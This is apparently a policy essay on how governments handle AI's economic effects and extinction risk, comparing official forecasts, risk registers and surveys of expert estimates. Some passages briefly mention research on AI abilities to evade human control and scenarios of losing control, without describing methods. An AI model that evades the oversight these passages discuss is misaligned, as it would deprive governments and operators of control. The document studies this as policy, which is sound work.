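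The International Monetary Fund (IMF) treats AI mainly as a source of demand. In October it forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, assuming that the boom in AI demand moderates (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). The IMF wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether AI will also make economies more productive (quoted in Business Standard, *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*, 2026). Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami" and estimated that it would reach around 40% of jobs worldwide (quoted in The Korea Times, 2026). That figure includes jobs that AI improves as well as jobs it eliminates, so it is compatible with the growth forecast. But a finance minister could draw very different conclusions from the speech and the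 forecast about how much to prepare.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) comes closest to leaving AI out. In *Employment Projections* (August 2026), BLS projects that the US economy will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, a rise of 3.5%, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. BLS assumes that technology will progress as it has in the past. It says it has no data on how AI's productivity gains would differ between industries, and that adjustments without such data would be "highly speculative". It does allow for AI in particular occupations. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, partly through automation, and the number of data scientists to grow by 34.6%.

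BLS also assumes full employment in the final year, which matters more than its assumption about technology. Total employment then follows from the size of the labour force, so the method could not project AI leaving millions of people out of work, whatever productivity figure BLS chose. The assumption is sensible for comparing occupations, which is what careers advisers want from the projections, but it means the total is not evidence that AI won't cause unemployment.

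| Forecaster | Baseline assumption about AI | Main reason | Other published work on alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Adds 0.1 points to productivity growth, 2026–36 | Wider adoption of generative AI | Director's answers to Congress on what could lower debt |
| OBR | Adds 0.2 points a year by the medium term | Expected gains from adoption, with uncertain timing | Scenarios for faster and slower productivity growth |
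| IMF | AI demand moderates | Productivity gains not yet visible | A scenario-planning exercise in December 2025 |
| BLS | Technology progresses at its historical pace | No data on differences between industries | Ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI |

All four forecasters have considered AI and explained their choice, which is more than they need to do to pass the modest test of neglect. Their numbers may still be badly wrong, or the departments using them may never ask what happens if they are.

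### What half a percentage point is worth

Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point in annual growth compound over time. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives average economic growth, after inflation, of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Suppose AI raises that to 2.3%. After ten years, the economy would be about 5% larger than CBO projects ((1.023 ÷ 1.018)¹⁰ ≈ 1.05).

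CBO projects federal debt of $56 trillion in 2036, according to CRFB's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), a summary by a group that campaigns for lower deficits. CBO puts that at 120% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $46.7 trillion. If GDP were 5% larger, it would be $49 trillion, and the same debt would be 114% of GDP. The debt would also be smaller, because the government would collect more tax. The last column of the table below assumes that the government collects 17.8% of the additional GDP, CBO's revenue share for 2036, and uses all of it to borrow less.

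| Growth per year, 2027–36 | GDP in 2036 | Debt, same dollar amount | Debt, after extra tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (CBO without its AI boost) | $46.2 trillion | 121% of GDP | 122% of GDP |
| 1.8% (CBO) | $46.7 trillion | 120% | 120% |
| 2.3% | $49.0 trillion | 114% | 110% |
| 3.0% (the Trump administration's expectation) | $52.5 trillion | 107% | 97% |

CBO's allowance for AI lowers projected debt by about two percentage points of GDP after a decade, while the administration's growth rate would bring debt slightly below its current 101% of GDP. These estimates leave out savings on interest, but they probably still overstate how much AI would reduce debt. Faster growth tends to raise interest rates, and some public spending rises with wages. Revenue may also grow more slowly than GDP if AI moves income from wages to profits. The OBR says that labour income has the highest effective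 tax rate of any tax base in Britain.

The British figures are just as sensitive. If productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than the OBR expects, annual borrowing could be about £50 billion lower by 2030–31, and if it grew half a point slower, £40 billion higher. The government meets its main fiscal target, for 2029–30, by £15 billion. The target covers a slightly different measure in an earlier year, but the margin is plainly smaller than the amount by which borrowing could change because of uncertainty about productivity.

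### Why official baselines stay low

Economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics find relationships in past data and project them forward. They acknowledge that this method is "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past. They adjust for a new technology only when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change, and such evidence usually appears after the change has begun.

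The OBR is similarly reluctant to adjust for things unrelated to AI. It thinks Britain's Employment Rights Act will probably reduce potential output, but it left the Act out of the October forecast because the size of the effect was too uncertain. Since the OBR did include an estimate for AI, it can hardly be singling AI out for doubt. However, leaving out an effect of unknown size amounts to assuming that it is zero, which is seldom forecasters' best guess when they already believe they know its direction.

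The OBR also has good reason to doubt predictions that productivity growth will accelerate, since it overestimated that growth for a decade. Over ten years it cut its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from around 2.2% to 1¼% because growth kept falling short, according to the OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*. It made the largest single cut, of 0.6 points, in November 2017, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters*. It cut another 0.3 points in November 2025, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025).

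Past productivity growth is uncertain too. In September 2026 Britain's statistics office published a new way of estimating working hours, which raised its estimate of growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. The difference is three times what the OBR expects from AI, and the revision came too late for the October forecast. The estimate of output per worker, which matters more for tax revenue, hardly changed. But statisticians are still revising productivity growth for 2015, so they are unlikely to detect an extra 0.2 points from AI until years after it has begun.

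A five-year forecast also ends too soon to include most of the effect. In November 2025 the OBR said AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). Readers who see only the 0.2 points in the five-year tables may take that for the OBR's whole view.

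Divided responsibility makes it easy for each office to leave the question to another. In July 2025, the Treasury was asked in a written parliamentary question whether it had modelled AI's possible effects on the public finances. Treasury minister Emma Reynolds replied in *Economic Situation* (2025) that the OBR was responsible for assessing the outlook. She referred to the OBR again in September, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), when answering a question about productivity gains. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) explains that the OBR assumes no shocks and takes stated government policy as given, so it cannot include a programme for displaced workers that the government has never announced.

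This division serves a good purpose, stopping chancellors from choosing convenient forecasts, but it leaves unclear who should work out what the government would do if AI departed from the baseline. Treasury officials may be doing that work without publishing it.

Assumptions in federal projections also carry over into state ones. BLS says that state agencies use its national projections to prepare their own, and that policymakers rely on both when they allocate money for education and training. In *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*, for example, Cunningham (2026) explains that the state builds BLS's research on AI into its projections to 2034. This is sensible, since few states could afford to do the research themselves, but it means that a single cautious judgement at BLS can shape what colleges teach across the country.

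### How far economists disagree

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy, and estimated that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He then estimated that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 points a year. CBO's assumption is somewhat higher, and the OBR's is about three times as high.

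*AI and Growth* (2024), by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, uses the same formula with different estimates of the exposed tasks and the savings. Its median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. The two sides therefore agree on much of the theory but disagree about how much work AI can do and how soon firms will find it profitable.

They also disagree about whether to count abilities that AI does not have yet. Acemoglu based his estimated savings on experiments with the AI assistants of the early 2020s. BCG's *The UK's 1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* puts the British gain at 0.3 to 0.8 points a year using only current capabilities, and says the OECD's comparable scenarios, which assume that capabilities expand, are higher. BCG sells AI advice, so its range deserves some suspicion, but its distinction is useful. An estimate based on one year's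 AI will be too low for a decade in which AI keeps improving, unless firms are slow to use it. Acemoglu's calculation also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work. It leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which matter most to economists who expect a transformation.

The investor and film director Charles Ferguson thinks that economists as a profession underestimate AI. In *Charles Ferguson worries that our policymaking infrastructure is incapable* (2026), he accuses them of seeing only a "smooth equilibrium of self-adjusting markets" and of dismissing extreme outcomes, both good and bad. As evidence, he mostly cites their record, including some economists' support for financial deregulation before the 2008 crash and a 2004 article, arranged by Goldman Sachs, that praised unregulated derivatives.

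Economists did misjudge derivatives, but that is weak evidence that they are misjudging AI. Ferguson offers no estimate of his own, and when the OBR has been wrong about productivity, it has been too optimistic. He also discloses investments in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, whose value depends partly on people agreeing with him. To his credit, he criticises technologists almost as harshly, including himself for once believing that his software for building websites would help to liberate the world. His strongest point is his complaint about extreme outcomes. An economist who can defend 0.1 points as the most likely figure should still explain to the finance ministry what would happen at 1.5.

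### What firms and young workers show so far

Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the low baselines. In the official survey that the OBR cites, 70% of British businesses reported using no AI in September, while 30% reported using at least one type, twice the share two years earlier. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census Bureau question.

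Effects on profits have been slower to appear. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Software development has a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Programmers still have to test the extra code, and people have to want the software.

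National productivity figures are harder to interpret. Output per worker in British information and communication grew at 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 1.3% in the preceding period. This is weak evidence of an AI boom, because the same industry managed 5.6% a year before the pandemic. Growth also accelerated in hotels and restaurants, where AI can have had little effect, and slowed in finance, where many people expected AI to help early. The OBR concludes only that it will keep watching the figures.

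The low baseline looks least reliable for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. As the title suggests, this should not be treated as the beginning of mass unemployment. Part of the gap might also have other causes, such as higher interest rates or a correction after pandemic-era hiring. Britain's labour market is weak too, with vacancies still falling, but an energy shock and higher interest rates make it hard to tell how much AI has contributed.

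These findings are compatible. AI can slow the hiring of junior staff well before it adds much to GDP, because when a firm stops recruiting graduates, they are affected immediately but the firm's output barely changes. A growth forecast of 0.1 or 0.2 points is therefore defensible on what was known in 2026, but a labour ministry can't infer from it that young people will be fine.

Optimistic officials have also made forecasts that the evidence didn't support. Lawder and Cowan, reporting on CBO's projections, wrote that Trump administration officials predicted American growth of 3–4% in 2026, partly because of investment in AI data centres. By October the IMF expected 2.3%.

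### Planning for more than one future

When nobody knows which estimate of AI's effect on growth is right, a ministry can plan for several. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) notes that estimates range from modest gains to transformative ones, and presents illustrative scenarios. According to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*, the 2030s would be the strongest decade for world growth since the 1970s under the optimistic assumptions, but under the less optimistic ones AI would not fully reverse the current slowdown. Poorer countries with weak digital infrastructure could fall further behind.

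The IMF held a scenario-planning workshop in December 2025 and published *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) the following April. The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) set out alternative paths for productivity. In the United States, members of Congress asked what might make debt lower than CBO projects. CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* lists a post in which the agency's director recaps his answers, including those on economic growth.

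Scenarios about growth alone can leave out what social ministries need to know. The OBR has published separate estimates of the fiscal effects of faster productivity growth and of unemployment peaking at around 7%. The unemployment scenario would add an average of £20 billion a year to borrowing. AI could plausibly raise output and reduce jobs for particular workers at the same time. Adding the two estimates together would not give the combined fiscal effect, because tax revenue would depend on who received the extra income.

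An assumption that is cautious for one department can also be risky for another. A finance ministry that assumes AI will have little economic effect avoids planning to spend revenue that never arrives. The same assumption is risky for an employment ministry, because if it proves wrong, there will be no retraining places and too few staff to process benefit claims. Instead of using one baseline for both purposes, a government could keep the low figure in its budget and require the employment ministry to prepare for much faster change.

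### New Zealand's productivity strategy

Critics in New Zealand complain instead that their government has planned for AI's benefits and left out its harms. In May 2026, nearly a year after the government published its AI strategy, McGavin, Lensen and Mudgway wrote for Radio New Zealand that the government's leadership on AI ignores anything without the words "productivity" or "efficiency". Nine months earlier, they had joined other experts in an open letter asking for regulation and a body responsible for AI. Of the political parties they approached, only the Greens signed.

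They say AI is already causing harm: chatbots have encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, users have developed delusions, and AI-made sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults have increased hugely. They also complain that the New Zealand government sent no observer to the year's summit on military AI, though it had attended before. They write that the country has yet to consider how it would handle the displacement of workers or other safety risks. If they are right, New Zealand is neglecting both present and distant problems, so attention to the distant ones can't explain its neglect of the present ones.

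The article is an opinion piece, and two of its three writers run an AI firm, LensenMcGavin AI, which might gain work from stricter rules. Their warning about large-scale displacement also looks less urgent given their claims that most organisations get no return from AI and that most public-sector trials are not working. Those claims don't weaken their point about sexual images or vulnerable teenagers, because a tool can fail to raise productivity and still do harm.

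The New Zealand government chose what it called a light-touch approach to regulation, on the grounds that existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already apply to AI. If those laws work, a strategy about productivity doesn't need to repeat them. Critics cite a figure of 81% of New Zealanders wanting AI regulation, which is evidence of public demand for new rules but not of whether existing laws are failing.

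Whether this is neglect depends on what the responsible agencies are doing, most of which won't appear in the strategy. A privacy regulator with enough staff to pursue complaints about AI, or police who can trace the makers of abusive images, would be strong evidence against neglect. If the agencies have the legal powers but not the staff or money to use them on AI, the government is relying on laws that it hasn't equipped them to enforce.

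## Setting aside the risk of human extinction

The risk of human extinction has no victims yet who could complain, and no monthly figures track it. By contrast, parents can complain to a minister when a chatbot harms their teenager, and unemployment figures come out every month whether or not a labour ministry has planned for AI. Many of the people with most to lose from extinction are too young to vote or do not exist yet. History is also little help, because extinction would leave nobody to study it. Humanity has survived every hazard so far, but it has lived alongside capable AI for only a few years.

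Responsibility for the risk is split among ministries. A health ministry plans for pandemics and a defence ministry for nuclear war, but it is rarely anyone's job to deal with extinction itself. In Britain, the science department keeps the government's register of AI risks and also promotes the AI industry.

The risk of human extinction from AI also reminds people of films, which gives an official who fears ridicule a reason to avoid the subject. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews from 2022, experts complained that science fiction had shaped the dominant stories about AI. One pointed out that AGI disasters are easy to talk about because they make vivid stories, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. Resembling a film plot isn't evidence against a risk either.

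The evidence for extinction risk consists mainly of arguments about what very capable systems would do and tests of current models. According to Kanishka Narayan, a junior science minister, the UK AI Security Institute studies abilities that could help AI evade human control and models' tendency to act in unintended ways. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers, describes the pathways to losing control as theoretical and their likelihood and impact as uncertain. An official who wrongly dismisses extinction risk may learn of the mistake only when it is too late to change the plan, whereas a finance ministry learns within a few years whether its growth forecast was wrong.

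### Why rare catastrophes get little attention

In the tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource such as a fishery each gain by overusing it. Societies sometimes solve this problem because they can watch the stocks shrink and try different rules. *The tragedy of the uncommons*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), describes how people misjudge and mismanage catastrophes that are too rare for anyone to learn from experience. Wiener considers this inability to learn a better reason to act early than uncertainty. He attributes the neglect of these catastrophes to an "unavailability heuristic", mass numbing and underdeterrence.

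People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall examples. Yudkowsky (2008), a writer who has long warned about AI, illustrates this by asking whether a random English word is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people choose the first because words that start with R come to mind more easily, but R is more common as the third letter. Such experiments are well established. Wiener extends this to argue that people will underrate a catastrophe they cannot recall, so experts should worry about it more than the public does.

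That prediction does not fit the survey results well. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people how likely extinction from any cause was within about a century. The median answers were 5% in the United States and 15% in China, while a group of experts had given 6%. But laypeople's answers depend on how the question is asked. In an earlier study that asked when extinction would happen, only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less. People who have never thought about extinction may write down a fairly small number when a survey asks for a percentage.

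Mass numbing means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people at risk. Coleman and colleagues tested for a similar effect by asking 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Other participants, chosen at random, first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. The world's population is about 8,000 times larger, so anyone who weighed each life equally would set a far lower threshold for extinction than for the city. Considering the city first lowered the threshold for extinction, but only to 9.5%. It did not detectably change how participants divided resources between preventing extinction and needs such as health care and education.

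In another experiment, the researchers gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size. Most learned the method, but they gave extinction no higher priority. Their median estimate of its likelihood was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. If officials are similar, a briefing that explains the arithmetic will not change what they do.

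In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that people in British and US samples want to prevent extinction but don't consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone but allows recovery. Both catastrophes kill nearly the same number of people, so someone who cares mainly about those now alive could hold this view after careful thought rather than out of numbness.

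Underdeterrence is the idea that the threat of punishment does not restrain people from causing a catastrophe that would leave nobody to punish them. A company can lose no more than it owns, whether it kills ten thousand people or everyone. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch (2016) makes the related, more general argument that institutions and governments can have rational incentives to treat the risk of unpredictable deaths as lower than it is. He suggests correcting this through regulation or compulsory liability insurance. Voters also seldom reward politicians for preventing a disaster.

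The evidence for these causes is uneven. Laboratory experiments support the claims about memory and numbers, but the participants were laypeople, and applying the results to ministers is conjecture. Ministers have advisers and formal procedures that should correct for gut feeling. Underdeterrence is an economic argument that nobody has tested on extinction.

### What a 0.1% chance amounts to

One way to compare rare and common disasters is by expected deaths, the number of people a disaster would kill multiplied by its probability. The United Kingdom has about 69 million people, so a 0.1% chance of killing all of them is 0.001 × 69,000,000 = 69,000 expected deaths.

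The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen at 5–25% within five years. A 0.1% chance of human extinction over the same period would mean 69,000 expected deaths in Britain. A 5% chance of a pandemic that killed 1.38 million people there would mean the same number, as would a 25% chance of one that killed 276,000. An official who accepted that estimate of extinction risk and planned by expected deaths would have to take it as seriously as either pandemic risk.

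British transport planners value the deaths that a road scheme should prevent at a standard rate of roughly £2 million each. At that rate, eliminating a 0.1% chance of extinction would be worth about £138 billion. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a funding consortium, is distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems pursuing their operators' goals. The project would justify its cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by about one in five million.

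That last result should make people uneasy, because no one can measure a change of one in five million, and the same calculation would justify almost any £27 million project whose backers claimed such an effect. Expected deaths describe the size of a risk. A ministry also has to know whether its spending would reduce that risk, and even heavy British spending might achieve nothing if the decisive mistakes happened in California.

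### What experts and forecasters estimate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and experts on extinction risks estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. Coleman and colleagues report that the median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 6% among the 80 experts and 1% among the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the AI specialists gave 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%.

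The institute's follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. Those concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Long discussion barely narrowed the gap. In an older, often quoted survey, machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction following human-level AI.

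Britain's risk register uses a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards. The table below spreads each estimate evenly over the years to 2100 to show where it would fall on the register's scale.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Chance in five years, if spread evenly | Register's likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 0.195% | Under 0.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.02% | Under 0.2% |
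| Concerned group, 2024 | 20% | 1.5% | 1–5% |
| Sceptical group, 2024 | 0.12% | 0.01% | Under 0.2% |

The 2024 figures include catastrophes short of extinction, so the two pairs aren't strictly comparable. Spreading the risk evenly is also unrealistic, because someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 would put much of the risk within the five years, while someone who thinks it is decades away would put nearly all of it later.

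None of these numbers deserves much confidence. People usually become experts on extinction because it worries them, and superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve in months or a few years. The tournament also ended just before the release of ChatGPT. The estimates are useful mainly because they show how much well-informed people disagree, and that even the sceptics put the risk above zero.

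### Should disputed probabilities drive policy?

As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, there is no past data to calibrate these estimates against. Philosophers have a related objection called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the wallet. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can dictate policy by describing a frightening enough outcome.

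In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he is hardly neutral, but the principle is ordinary safety engineering. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. Neither group had large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. As for the mugging, Price says the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

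His target is less convincing. He takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species. But a flight lasts a few hours, and he doesn't say what period or activity the limit for AI would cover. A one in 10 million chance per day is a much higher risk than the same chance per century.

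Pascal's mugging is also a much weaker objection if a government counts only the people it currently serves. The worst possible outcome for Britain is then 69 million deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance of that amounts to 0.07 expected deaths, too few to concern a minister. Tiny probabilities dominate the calculation only if it includes trillions of future people, and the case for a ministry studying the risk does not depend on including them.

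Disagreement about a probability doesn't make it small. An official who gave equal weight to the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters would estimate an extinction risk of about 1.7% by 2100. If she gave the superforecasters nine times as much weight, she would still get 0.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly object that the average of two uncalibrated guesses is another uncalibrated guess. But planning as if the risk were zero also relies on an uncalibrated guess.

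Both sides could accept Wiener's argument that a government should compare the risks of acting with the risks of not acting, because precautions can have catastrophic side effects. For instance, restricting AI in one country might give the lead to a more reckless one.

### What the risk registers contain

A national risk register is the obvious place to look for official attention to rare disasters. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of an internal assessment. AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor.

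In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition of the risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say that it would. He replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a gradual, long-term one, and that the science department's separate AI risk register did include loss of control, but he did not say how likely it was.

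The 2026 edition has 95 entries, counting linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) reports that seven of its risks are new. According to the government's guide, the additions cover cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure, disruption of data infrastructure, digital failure, interference in democracy, disruption to criminal justice, and accidental damage to the gas network. Loss of control over AI is not among them, and the guide gives no likelihood for it. The guide describes AI as making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, and also as a chronic risk.

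The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 long-term risks and has a chapter on AI. The chapter discusses biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses, cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons. It warns that AI may outpace safety measures, but it never describes AI escaping human control.

The British government is aware of the risk, and one department has recorded it, but the documents that emergency planners and businesses use leave it out. Narayan was asked in the same month how the government coordinates departments' preparations for loss of control. He acknowledged that many experts take the possibility seriously, then described the AI Security Institute's research and the Alignment Project, neither of which coordinates departments. The government may have confidential arrangements, and the guide says that the register omits some highly sensitive subjects.

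There are reasonable arguments for leaving human extinction out of the register. Local emergency planners can prepare for floods but can do nothing about a rogue superintelligence, and listing it might only frighten people. But Britain's inability to prevent a disaster can't be the reason, because the register includes a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies. Low probability isn't a sufficient reason either, since the register's likelihood scale has a band for anything under 0.2%.

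The register's method may explain more. Officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. A flood plan is still useful without freak events, but for AI this method may exclude the outcome that people are worried about. The impact scale also stops at five, for "catastrophic". The government has just raised the failure of water supplies to five, and the death of everyone in Britain could score no higher. Even officials without the instinctive insensitivity to numbers that Coleman's participants showed could not record the difference on this scale.

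Comparable exercises elsewhere cover the subject at greater length, though they are not government registers. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how researchers applied the British method to AI in Australia. They asked 64 experts to assess five national-scale threats, including AI agents that act unreliably, and concluded that existing safeguards were inadequate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing the risk of losing control, but it sets priorities for researchers and does not oblige any ministry to prepare.

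### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think governments already give extinction too much attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article itself complains that wealthy people in rich countries worry about future suffering while ignoring actual suffering in poorer ones. Some critics add that extinction warnings are a form of marketing.

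The claim that attention to extinction distracts from AI's present harms depends on several premises. Attention to AI must be limited, and extinction must take up attention that present harms would otherwise get. That loss must reduce action against present harms, and it must outweigh the value of the attention to extinction.

A prime minister can deal with only a few subjects at a time, as Jones and Baumgartner's theory implies, but the attention available for AI isn't fixed. An extinction warning can bring AI to the attention of someone who was thinking about hospitals, and she may then ask about chatbots in schools as well.

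*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether concern about extinction displaces other concerns. It reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be, and in the third they rated all three.

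The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the first experiment, readers of extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. In the second, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. This offers some support for the distraction claim, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

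These are sound experiments on public opinion, but they can't show what happens in governments. Participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a committee that uses its only hearing to discuss extinction can't use it to discuss fraud. Participants also read only five headlines, a brief exposure compared with years of campaigning. Hoes and Gilardi make a narrower claim than some of their supporters do. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites their study in arguing that people should generally assume distraction claims are false, a much broader claim than one about headlines and survey ratings.

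British official documents offer a little evidence that concern about extinction has not crowded out government action on present harms. The *Chronic risks analysis* has more on fraud, bias and jobs than on loss of control, and one would expect the reverse if crowding out had occurred. One country is too few to generalise from, though, and spending may follow a different pattern from published documents, because a pound that the Alignment Project spends on controlling advanced AI is not available to a regulator investigating biased hiring software.

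Any displacement of attention from other AI risks is easier to justify the more probable extinction is. Someone who puts the probability near zero will object to spending even an hour of a minister's time on it, but an hour seems reasonable at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Price thinks choosing between the two kinds of risk is mostly unnecessary because good regulation has to deal with both, and decisions made now may constrain later ones. A duty on companies to report serious incidents would help with both. But a ban on AI-made sexual images would do nothing about loss of control, and a legislature with time for one bill would have to choose between that ban and a bill that did.

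Campaigners have their own reason to discuss both present harms and extinction. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the European think tank CFG and two partner organisations, argues that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. It recommends talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs, which raise public concern about AI more effectively. If CFG is right, extinction warnings get too little attention to distract people much from other issues, and discussing present harms is more likely to interest people in the larger risk.

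Researchers could test whether extinction risk and other AI risks compete for governments' attention by counting the committee hours, staff and money that each received before and after a prominent extinction warning, such as the statement that leading scientists and company heads signed in May 2023. They would also need to account for ChatGPT, which was released six months earlier and increased interest in AI generally.

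## Accepting the warnings without acting on them

Some officials accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and still change little about what their governments do. Cohen's term for this is implicatory denial. Giving these officials more information is unlikely to help, because they are already informed. Implicatory denial is also hard to prove, because people who agree about a danger can disagree about what to do. A critic therefore has to show that an official's actions fall short of the official's own stated beliefs.

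### What the Biden administration expected and prepared

Ben Buchanan advised President Biden on AI. In March 2025, six weeks after Biden left office, Buchanan discussed that work with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade, according to *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (Lee, 2025).

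Buchanan told Klein that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office and that the next team would have to address. The foundation included export controls on advanced chips, meant to gain time, and new institutions such as the American AI Safety Institute. Klein objected that nearly everything the administration had asked of AI companies was voluntary. (The accord that company heads signed at the White House in September 2026 was still voluntary.) He asked why, if the technology was so important, nobody could explain what to do about it. Buchanan answered that a government has to understand a policy before adopting it. He saw no contradiction in expecting transformative AI soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

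On LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI, one reader of the interview replied that a government that believed this would already be nationalising AI companies or banning their work. The reader doubted that AGI was close, but thought even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 was enough to justify decisive action.

Contrary to what this reply assumes, someone could accept Buchanan's whole forecast and still oppose drastic measures. Nationalisation could put a very powerful technology in the hands of one president, and an American ban could leave the work to other countries. His defence is weaker on planning, because the uncertainty that justifies not passing a sweeping law does not justify going without contingency plans.

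The foundation also depended on successors who wanted to build on it. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. By late 2026, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute was receiving about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

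Other critics attacked the forecast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, agreed that AGI would matter a great deal but thought Klein was far too certain that it was imminent. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens. If Marcus is right, the Biden administration may have lost little by not doing more about AGI. Buchanan could still be in implicatory denial, since that depends on whether he acted on what he believed, but his institutions and chip controls make him a doubtful example of it.

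### Britain's warnings and its laws

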